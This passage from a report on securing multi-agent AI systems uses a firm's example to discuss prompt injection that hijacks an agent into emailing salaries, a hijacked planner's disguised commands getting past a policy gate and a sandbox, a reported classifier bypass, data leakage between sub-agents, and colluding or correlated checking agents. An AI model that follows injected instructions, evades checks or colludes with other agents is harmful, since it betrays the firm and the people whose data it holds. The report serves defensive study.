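Here *T ⊔ U = U*, so the mixture is untrusted if either part is, and only people who may read both parts may read the mixture. A context window gets the combined label of everything in it, because any of it could influence what the model does next.

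Suppose the finance director again asks which invoices are due, and the Harlow email goes straight into the model's context window. The director is allowed to read payroll. The email takes over the model, which opens payroll as the attacker wanted.

| What enters the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and the director's question | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
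| Harlow email | Untrusted; the director and Harlow | Untrusted; the director and Harlow |
| The 40 salaries | Trusted; the director | Untrusted; the director |

The model now generates a call to email the salaries to Harlow. Before the program sends anything, a policy engine, which is ordinary code, checks the call against two rules. The first forbids emails to outsiders when the context is untrusted, and this context has been untrusted since the Harlow email arrived. The second requires every recipient to be among the permitted readers, and by now the director is the only one. Either rule alone blocks the email, and the engine can apply both without recognising the injection or understanding what the email was about. The model can still give the director the list of invoices, because the director may read everything in the context.

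The second rule also works when there is no attacker. If the model mixes up two tasks and puts a salary into a legitimate letter to Harlow, the check blocks the letter.

But the first rule would also block a harmless reply to Harlow saying the firm will pay on Friday. Once the agent has read one outside email, it can't write to any outsider for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result in a variable whenever adding it to the context would change the context's label. As in Willison's pattern and CaMeL, a second model with no tools can then extract what the agent needs, here in a fixed format that the firm's rules can treat as safe. But FIDES hides only data that would reduce the agent's permissions.

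FIDES is therefore partly a split design, and Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo help show what each part contributes. No attack succeeded when suitable rules were in force. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES with its hidden variables and second model, so the protection came from the checks. The second model helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. With the rules off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. GPT-4o and o1 are old, and newer models may handle variables better, but the policy engine blocks the same calls whichever model requests them.

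Someone still has to choose the labels and rules, and those can be too coarse. For example, a bank might ask for the firm's total wage bill. That total is calculated from 40 salaries that only the director may read, so it carries the same restriction, and the check will block it unless somebody has made an exception for totals. A label that lists who may read a salary also doesn't record what they may use it for, so it can't limit Dana's manager to using her salary for a pay review.

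The formal guarantee also covers only information that passes directly into a call, which Costa and colleagues say is enough to stop most practical injection attacks. Someone might still learn something from whether the agent acts at all. For example, if it emails only employees who are due a pay rise, anyone who sees the list of recipients can tell who is getting one.

### The separation-of-duties experiment

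In accounting, separation of duties means that nobody can both propose a sensitive transaction and approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied this to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes each action, a policy gate allows or refuses it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. The layer around the planner is 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules rather than three more agents, and the gate uses no language model.

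Jing assumes that an attacker already controls the planner, so the experiment measures how much a hijacked agent can do. Anthropic and OpenAI instead tested how often injections succeed.

The benchmark's 313 cases include 54 ordinary jobs, 74 openly dangerous commands and 122 dangerous commands in disguise. Another 31 cases involve tampering with an action or its approval, and 32 break part of the system, for example by removing the policy file, to test whether the system then refuses to act. Jing tested eight variants with different sets of protections. The main attack figures come from 117 of the disguised commands, because the other five could not have run on any system.

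| Variant | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Attack success rate, one attempt each | Ordinary jobs refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% | 0 |
| Gate that reads the command text | 51 | 43.6% | 0 |
| Full set of roles | 36 | 30.8% | 0 |
| The same, with a check that files haven't changed since approval | 36 | 30.8% | 0 |
| The same again, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 6 |

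The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, a part of the operating system that limits which files a program can touch. The gate predicts what a command will do from its text, so a disguised command can get past it. The sandbox acts when the command tries to access a file, so the wording doesn't matter. The firm's bank could provide similar protection by letting the firm's account pay only listed payees. The bank would then refuse a transfer to a thief's account even if a program that reads payment requests mistook that account for Harlow's.

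The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. That is about a quarter of the 106 attacks that the complete system prevented, but Jing added the sandbox last, so any attack that both the gate and the sandbox would have stopped counts towards the gate's total. In a separate test, Jing ran 88 of the disguised commands with the real sandbox on and then off. Turning it on stopped 45. This is a larger share than 27 out of 117, as you would expect if the gate had already stopped many of the attacks that a sandbox would catch. The switch also changed how the system handled requests for approval, so the sandbox may not account for the whole difference.

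The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the two often gave different results in individual cases. Three of the five attacks deleted files in the area where the agent was allowed to work. Another showed that enforced permissions cover only what their designers thought to enforce. It could delete a file outside that area because the sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside it but blocked deletion on only one of the computer's disks.

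The check for changed files made no difference to the disguised commands, but it raised the share of tampering attempts that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In the firm, a hijacked agent might get approval for a payment of £480 and then change the form to £4,800. Jing's executor would detect the change because it compares a digital fingerprint of what it is about to run with the fingerprint of what the gate approved. Each approval also works only once. Jing added both protections after tests showed that the earlier versions failed, and no design review had found either fault.

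The checks blocked 6 of 54 ordinary jobs, or 11.1%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which didn't allow work in the temporary folder. The gate did allow it, and nobody had made the two lists agree. The firm would have the same problem if its payment program accepted a new supplier that wasn't yet on the bank's list.

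### A second agent or an enforced permission

Jing also tried relying on the model's own judgment, telling three models to get approval before any dangerous action and then having them judge 150 of the cases five times each. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. The same model often gave different answers to the same case, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

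These scores overstate how many attacks would succeed at a firm that sent requests for confirmation to a person. Jing counts such a request as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, as its instructions told it to do when an action was dangerous. The gate's figures are counted the same way, so it may also perform better with a person present.

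Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that a second agent alone would protect the firm. If a second model reads the first one's request and has no better basis for refusing it, the attacker has to fool two models instead of one. Jing cites an industry analysis that warns that agents may approve one another's requests. In the OpenClaw experiment, by contrast, the second agent helped because the two agents had different tools. Likewise, in the FIDES tests, the second model didn't stop the attacks until the policy engine was on. In all three cases, the security came mainly from permissions that code enforced, and a designer can enforce many of these around a single model.

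A second agent is still useful when a task depends on untrusted text. If the model that reads the Harlow email also has the payment tool, the checks must either allow a tainted request or block it. Having a separate agent read the email gives the checks something narrower to approve.

### One model for the public and for vetted users

Companies that develop models face a version of the firm's problem, because security teams want help finding holes in their software before criminals do, and criminals want the same help. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of vetted organisations. Both had the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

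The two audiences are kept apart by classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests or answers on restricted topics. According to Anthropic's June system card, the company's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. First, in every conversation, a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a second language model reads the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

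At launch, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Someone with an innocent question about a virus would still get an answer. Developers who built products on Fable got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests in most of its apps still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to Opus 5.

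A classifier is a different kind of check from the ones in Progent and FIDES. Code can establish with certainty whether Harlow is on a list of permitted readers, but it takes judgment to decide whether a question about a toxin comes from a doctor or a poisoner. Anthropic has moved that judgment to another model, which can mistake a doctor for a poisoner or a poisoner for a doctor.

Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests Anthropic meant to catch, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom rarely ask about viruses or software exploits. A biologist's experience was quite different. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart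 of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Many of these refusals were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards is then likely to reach only the harmless requests in this margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It chose to inconvenience many honest users rather than hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

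Anthropic has since narrowed some of the restrictions. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

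Because the two versions share their weights, the difference in their scores roughly shows how much the safeguards reduce performance in ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss is small for most users but large for the few who work in a restricted field.

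A check can treat two groups of users differently only if it can identify which group each user belongs to. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to establish a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had exposed little that was unique to Fable.

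People also need to know when a check has acted. Anthropic's safeguard against frontier AI development was at first invisible to users, but within days the company began openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people quickly notice mistaken refusals, but this is true only if the system tells them it has refused.

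### Who gets the fuller version

Users can now apply for vetting through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Each lifts only the safeguards that interfere with the applicant's work, so a biologist in the life sciences programme still faces the cybersecurity restrictions. This applies the principle of least privilege to people. It depends on good vetting because, unlike a classifier, which checks each request, a verification programme mostly checks the applicant beforehand and then allows requests that would be refused from a stranger.

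OpenAI opened a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Security professionals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their teams. In April, OpenAI began offering vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work. Anthropic's November benchmark table also lists a GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic gives its two audiences the same weights and changes the checks around them, whereas OpenAI has also changed the weights. A member of the public can't reach the more permissive OpenAI model by fooling a classifier on the ordinary one. But the ordinary model may still have most of the same knowledge, so OpenAI needs safeguards on both.

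### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could go further and make a public model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted learning the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training. However, they could still use dangerous information that appeared in their context window, for example from a search tool.

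The main advantage of filtering the training data is that the protection remains even if someone steals the model's weights. Fable's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls, so a thief who copied the weights could use the model without them. Anthropic judged in June that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, perhaps by stealing the weights. It didn't think that such states were making this a priority. Filtering would leave fewer dangerous abilities in a stolen model, and it is one of the few protections available to developers who publish their weights.

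Removing knowledge selectively is harder, though. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that had never read about such toxins would be less useful to scientists developing new drugs. Its developer would have to train a second model for them, and might have to retrain the public model if the filter removed too much. By contrast, Anthropic loosened Fable's biology restrictions within two months by retraining only the classifier.

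It is also unclear how much filtering would achieve in the strongest models, which can work out things they haven't read. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy that could be dangerous elsewhere. The company had not trained it for this task, and the candidate changes were unpublished, yet the model outperformed specialised protein models. A filter can remove documents about a subject more easily than a model's general ability to reason about biology.

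All of these measures apply to one model at a time. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that a person can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them would do alone. The models they used are long out of date, but testing Fable alone, or Opus 4.8 alone, still can't establish what someone could do with both. Anthropic keeps records of Fable conversations for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Those records don't include what the same person asked another company's model.

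## What leaks between sub-agents?

A single agent can look up an order, search the inbox and check a payment in one context window. When a firm splits those jobs among several agents, they have to pass information to each other, and any of it may reach an agent, tool or file that doesn't need it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, notes that people often overlook these exchanges because users never see them.

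### One refund and its handoffs

Suppose a customer, Mr Reyes, asks why his refund has not arrived. No agent in the original split design has the whole answer, so the firm lets its agents question each other and share a file of notes. Mr Reyes's record holds his address, his past orders and a note that he returned a desk chair after a back operation.

| Handoff | What the next step needs | What may go with it |
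|---|---|---|
| Message: the customer agent asks the mail agent whether the supplier has the chair | The order number | The whole record, including the operation |
| Tool argument: the mail agent searches the inbox | The order number | His name and medical history, sent to the company that runs the email service |
| Shared memory: the mail agent saves what it found | "Chair received 3 June" | The supplier's full email, which lists other customers' returns |
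| Message: the customer agent asks the payment agent about the refund | The order number | The record again, plus the supplier's email |
| Message: the payment agent replies | "Refund due Friday" | His bank details |
| Log: the program records each step | The time, and whether the step worked | All of the above |

Mr Reyes then gets a short and correct answer. Anyone who checked only that answer would find nothing wrong with it.

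The message to the mail agent is the most dangerous. That agent reads email from strangers, which is why the firm kept customer records away from it. If a hostile email has taken it over, the attacker can now make it put Mr Reyes's address and medical history in a draft reply. The mail agent now has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, although nobody changed its permissions.

### How much the agents tell each other

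*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this kind of oversharing in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private facts, and the task needs about three of them. For example, an agent booking a follow-up appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

El Yagoubi and colleagues had five models attempt every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. After discarding 21 failures, they had 4,979 paired runs, which they call traces. They counted a run as a leak if even one unnecessary fact appeared. Most leaks were paraphrases, so the researchers used a language model as well as pattern matching to find them.

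| Where an unnecessary fact appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | No such messages | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | No such memory | 46.7% |
| Anywhere in the rows above | 43.2% | 68.9% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that using several agents raises total exposure by a factor of 1.6. But that row counts one place where a fact can appear for the single agent and three for the multi-agent system. The single agent sends no internal messages because it already has access to the whole store of facts. If access by an agent that doesn't need the fact counts as exposure, the single agent's score should be close to 100%.

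El Yagoubi and colleagues call only the comparison of final answers fair. The pair of agents did better on it by 16 percentage points, but dividing the work may not be the reason. The coordinator received more structured instructions, which could have made its answers shorter, and nobody tested the single agent with the same instructions.

The most important result for the firm is that in 41.7% of runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. An audit of final answers would therefore miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere (41.7 out of every 68.9). The paper describes 41.7% as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

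Messages between agents leaked information in 69.3% of runs with no attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks, so the agents were simply telling each other too much. This contradicts the paper's statement at one point that the high leak rate in messages was due to the attacks, which were included in half of the scenarios.

All five models date from 2024, and their leak rates differed widely. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. A current model might do much better than either. The software connecting the agents also didn't restrict their messages, so the agents had separate tasks but nothing enforced limits on the data they shared.

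In a follow-up, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with the model Qwen3-32B to see which agents received the protected facts. They added agents and changed how the agents were connected. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But even when nobody was attacking, a protected fact reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios with seven agents around a coordinator, and in 49.9% with seven in a hierarchy.

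The number of agents affected leakage less than how they were connected. When every agent could talk to every other, the leakage rate was about 45% with four, seven or ten agents. These rates depend on Ogundoyin and Ikram's strict rule that added agents got new roles but no new rights to see information. They also found a 150-fold difference in leakage between software frameworks, so the firm can't assume that its own system would behave like theirs.

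More than half of the disclosures in their longer conversations came when someone asked for confirmation. About 26% of those turns revealed the protected fact, compared with less than 3% of any other kind of turn. In the firm, the payment agent might ask whether this is the Mr Reyes on Mill Lane, and the customer agent might reply with all his identifying details.

### Sentences carry more than forms

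*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes context leakage, in which one person's data can surface in work for someone else. One cause is that models are usually trained on one user at a time, and the other is that agents hand work over in ordinary language.

A free-text message can carry confidential facts alongside necessary ones. The receiving agent can't tell which facts the sender included on purpose and which it should have removed. For example, "Customer is recovering from back surgery and is anxious about his refund" reads like useful background, so the payment agent may well repeat it in its reply or save it in the notes.

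Reid and colleagues recommend a form with fixed fields. In their example, an agent that sorts insurance claims passes on only the claim number, policy number, date of the incident, amount and supporting documents. They say a form limits this kind of leak but doesn't eliminate it. Their example shows why, since one of the supporting documents could be a full medical report.

Jacob and colleagues used similar forms to keep an attacker's instructions away from the acting agent. Here the form works in the other direction, limiting what data the customer agent can pass to the mail agent, which strangers can reach. Reid and colleagues don't measure how much leakage a form prevents, but a field meant for an order number has little room for a medical history.

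They also suggest placeholders, much like the labels in Willison's pattern. A program would fill in Mr Reyes's account number only after checking that the recipient is allowed to see it.

### When internal sharing becomes harm

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task requires, from a breach of confidentiality, in which the data reaches someone with no right to it. The first raises the risk of the second, because it creates more copies that could be stolen or mislaid. Their benchmark mainly measures breaches of policy. These can matter even if no outsider sees the data, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to limit unnecessary use of personal data.

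For most other purposes, the harm depends on who can reach the extra copy. The payment agent doesn't need information about Mr Reyes's operation, but it deals with nobody outside the firm, so it is unlikely to disclose it to a stranger. A copy held by the mail agent is much riskier because that agent writes to people outside the firm. A copy in a log might be harmless until six months later, when the firm gives a contractor access to fix a fault.

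Shared notes can turn an internal leak into an external one without any attacker. If the mail agent saves the supplier's whole email to the notes, the customer agent may open it the next day while helping somebody else and mention Mr Reyes's return to that person. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that leakage through memory was close to its maximum, while other channels leaked frequently but usually only partially.

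When an agent calls a tool that belongs to another company, the data in the call leaves the firm immediately. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool calls in a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model and found unnecessary private facts in 62% to 86% of them. Single agents also make tool calls, as in Dong and colleagues' planted-memo experiment, so a split adds to the problem only if it leads to more calls or gives the agents that make them more data than they need.

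### Which agents can reach which

The connections between agents affect how much a malicious agent can learn. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of four to six agents. In each group, one agent had a private document, another was an attacker posing as a helpful colleague, and the rest were ordinary.

The group's task never required the private facts. In one example, the private document was a child's adoption certificate, and the group had to explain what the identifier on such certificates is for. In each round, every agent saw the latest replies from the agents connected to it. After at most ten rounds, Liu and colleagues counted how many private facts appeared in the attacker's final message or could be inferred from it.

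| Connections among six agents | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| A hub, with the outer agents also in a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| A hub only | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| A circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| A branching tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| A chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

Distance explains much of the pattern. In a chain of Llama agents with the document held at one end, leakage fell by roughly half with each extra link between the attacker and the agent with the document. An attacker one link away obtained 21.8% of the facts, and the figures for two, three, four and five links were 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%.

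The choice of model affected leakage more than how the agents were connected. GPT-4o leaked less with every agent connected to every other than Llama did in a chain, and the differences between GPT-4o's arrangements are small enough to be mostly noise. Most leaks happened within the first three rounds, so cutting a long conversation short would not help much. Dates and places leaked most often, names much less, and official identifiers such as credit card numbers hardly ever.

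Liu and colleagues recommend few connections and long distances between sensitive agents and exposed ones. A coordinator that all the firm's agents talk to would make questions like Mr Reyes's easy to answer, but it would be one link from every agent. In the Llama group with a hub, the attacker obtained 26% to 31% of the facts when either it or its target was the hub, and 12.8% when both were outer agents. A long chain may also lose useful facts, such as the order number, because they travel along the same links.

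Hierarchies did well in this test and worst in Ogundoyin and Ikram's, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues tracked what reached one attacker, who was often several links away, while Ogundoyin and Ikram checked whether a fact reached any of the added agents. A hierarchy passes work down through intermediate managers, each of which also receives the data. It may therefore protect the firm from one bad agent at the far end while spreading data more widely in ordinary use.

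### Harmless answers that reveal a salary

Sometimes no agent reveals anything it should not, yet a person can work out the secret from their answers. Suppose the firm adds a reporting agent that tells managers the total wage bill but has no access to individual salaries. It reports £128,700 for March and £132,200 for April. The staff agent, which the firm now lets answer questions about who works there, says that one designer joined on 1 April and nobody left. If nobody else's pay changed, the designer earns

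£132,200 − £128,700 = £3,500 a month, or £42,000 a year.

As in the MemJoin cases, a rule that checks each answer separately would allow both. If the firm makes an exception for totals, as it might when a bank asks for its wage bill, it creates this problem unless it also limits how often it reports them. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents working in a chain, where each can meet its own privacy limit while the chain as a whole leaks a great deal.

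Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which each agent had a table that was harmless alone, such as customer numbers matched to names or to products. An attacker questioned the agents one after another and tried to combine their answers. Other questions required combining answers for a harmless purpose, so an agent that refused everything would score badly.

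The agents tried several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step from its own data before answering. In another, each agent also worked out what the person asking might already know and be trying to infer. In a third, the agents shared a record of all questions and answers so far and voted on each new request, and a single objection blocked it.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: attacks blocked / harmless questions answered | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
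|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Consider what the asker could infer | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Share the record and vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen and Gemini let harmful combinations through exactly as often as harmless ones, so they were not telling the two apart. GPT-5 did distinguish them, letting through 29.5% of the harmful combinations and 63.6% of the harmless ones.

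Voting gave the best balance for Gemini and came within a point or so of the best for the other two models. But it requires every agent to see what the others have told the attacker, which creates another internal channel and undoes part of the split. The two stronger defences also gave the agents a list of the combinations to protect, so the firm would have to think of subtracting one month's wage bill from the next before anybody tried it.

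Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday rate. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same kind of leak in ordinary runs by checking whether any of 172,949 pairs of agents together revealed a protected fact that neither had alone. Software flagged 503 pairs, but a manual check rejected all of them. In 60 pairs, one agent already had the fact, and the other 443 showed no sign of the true value.

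The two results are compatible because Patil and colleagues designed their tables to fit together, and nobody designed the other scenarios that way. Payroll data is more like the tables because totals, headcounts and start dates describe the same 40 people, so a curious manager needs only subtraction to work out one person's pay.

### Passing on less

Filtering only the final answer leaves internal messages unprotected. In one set of AgentLeak tests, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for messages and memory and tested it on 120 scenarios. It cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the facts it removed.

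A filter can avoid some of that loss by adjusting messages to their recipient. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter passes a fact to an agent with a right to it and disguises or removes it for anyone else. This reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% while preserving 94.1% of legitimate disclosures. Removing every protected fact the filter detected reduced unauthorised disclosure about as much, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of legitimate disclosures.

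Of the remaining disclosures, 95.5% happened because the filter failed to recognise the fact. Knowing the recipient doesn't help when the filter misses a paraphrase. *MNC* (2026) likewise found that redaction and access rules for individual facts could leave enough clues in internal messages for someone to infer the rest.

Another approach uses extra agents to check for private information. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) split the job of writing a meeting summary among three agents. One lists what happened, another marks what is private, and the last writes the summary. In a typical case from the ConfAIde test, colleagues plan a surprise party for Kate before she joins the call. The summary goes to everyone, including Kate, so it should mention the project deadline but not the party.

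| GPT-4o on ConfAIde | Revealed the secret | Left out public information |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| One agent, told to reason in steps | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Three agents | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Three agents, with the transcript hidden from the writer | 8.5% | 10.0% |

The paper's main result is a drop in leakage of 18 percentage points on ConfAIde and 19 on PrivacyLens. On ConfAIde, leakage fell from 23.0% to 5.0%, a relative reduction of 78%.

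However, one agent told to reason in steps leaked even less than three agents. The three agents left out less of what people needed to know, but they took about 24 seconds per summary, compared with 4 for a single agent with ordinary instructions. This setup also divides labour more than access, because in the standard version all three agents can read about the party. Even when Li and colleagues hid the transcript from the writing agent, it depended on another model to decide what was private.

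AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to a real split. It has one long-lived agent and many short-lived ones. Each short-lived agent starts with no personal information and has to request what it needs. A component called the data minimiser selects which parts of the user's profile the agent receives. If the minimiser rates a disclosure as too risky for the task, it can prompt the user to justify the request. A separate firewall checks everything that passes between the short-lived agent and outside services.

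On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the framework cut the average attack success rate across the four groups of tasks, with one attempt per attack, from 44.35% to 4.34%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but its table averages 44.35%.) Without an attack, the agent completed 82.0% of tasks with the framework and 83.8% without it. These figures cover the whole framework against one standard kind of prompt injection. They don't isolate the minimiser's effect or measure how many unnecessary facts it held back, so they are only indirect evidence that it would have kept Mr Reyes's operation out of the mail agent's inbox search.

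The system also adjusts the minimiser's prompts according to how well earlier tasks went, so contextual judgment still determines what an agent receives. The firm may need that judgment for requests it can't foresee. For refunds, it can write the rule itself and have a program send the mail agent only an order number.

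## Can sub-agents collude or fail together?

Suppose the firm adds a checking agent, which reads each supplier's email and compares it with the form the mail agent has filled in. In testing, each agent misses 5% of false invoices. If their misses are unrelated, both agents will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of false invoices, or one in 400. If they always miss the same ones, the rate stays at 5%, because the checking agent never catches anything the mail agent missed.

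The rate can rise above 0.25% if the agents separately make the same mistake because their models are alike, if an attack takes over one agent and spreads to the other, or if the agents collude, which means acting together toward an end the firm did not authorise. These problems need different remedies. For example, switching one agent to another developer's model may reduce shared mistakes, but it won't help much if the checking agent accepts whatever the mail agent tells it.

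### The same mistake twice

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each does so with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both do is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation for 15 open-weight models judging factual claims, partly by training classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal states. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

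| The two agents' misses | ρ | Both miss a false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.25% |
| As alike as models from different families | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| As alike as models from the same family | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Identical | 1 | 5% |

Using a different family reduces the shared misses by about a quarter. The firm would gain about as much by keeping the same family and cutting each agent's miss rate from 5% to 4%. Gorbett and colleagues' tests found a smaller benefit from mixing families. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the firm should test the pair it plans to use rather than rely on the models coming from different developers.

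Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

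Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of those items were ambiguous, though, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

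Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large panel fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The pairwise correlations predicted less than half that rate, although 17 is a small number to estimate from.

How the firm combines its checks also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of them, but the majority often outvoted it. Someone who needs a legal answer can't tell which dissenting model to believe, but a payment can wait, so the firm should let any one check hold it, even though this will delay more legitimate invoices.

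All these studies used ordinary questions, not ones written to fool two models at once. An attacker can look for an email that fools both models, like the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, so the firm's true rate could be higher than 1.5%. The checking agent would probably be more independent if it used different evidence, such as the purchase order, instead of reading the same email.

### From one agent to the next

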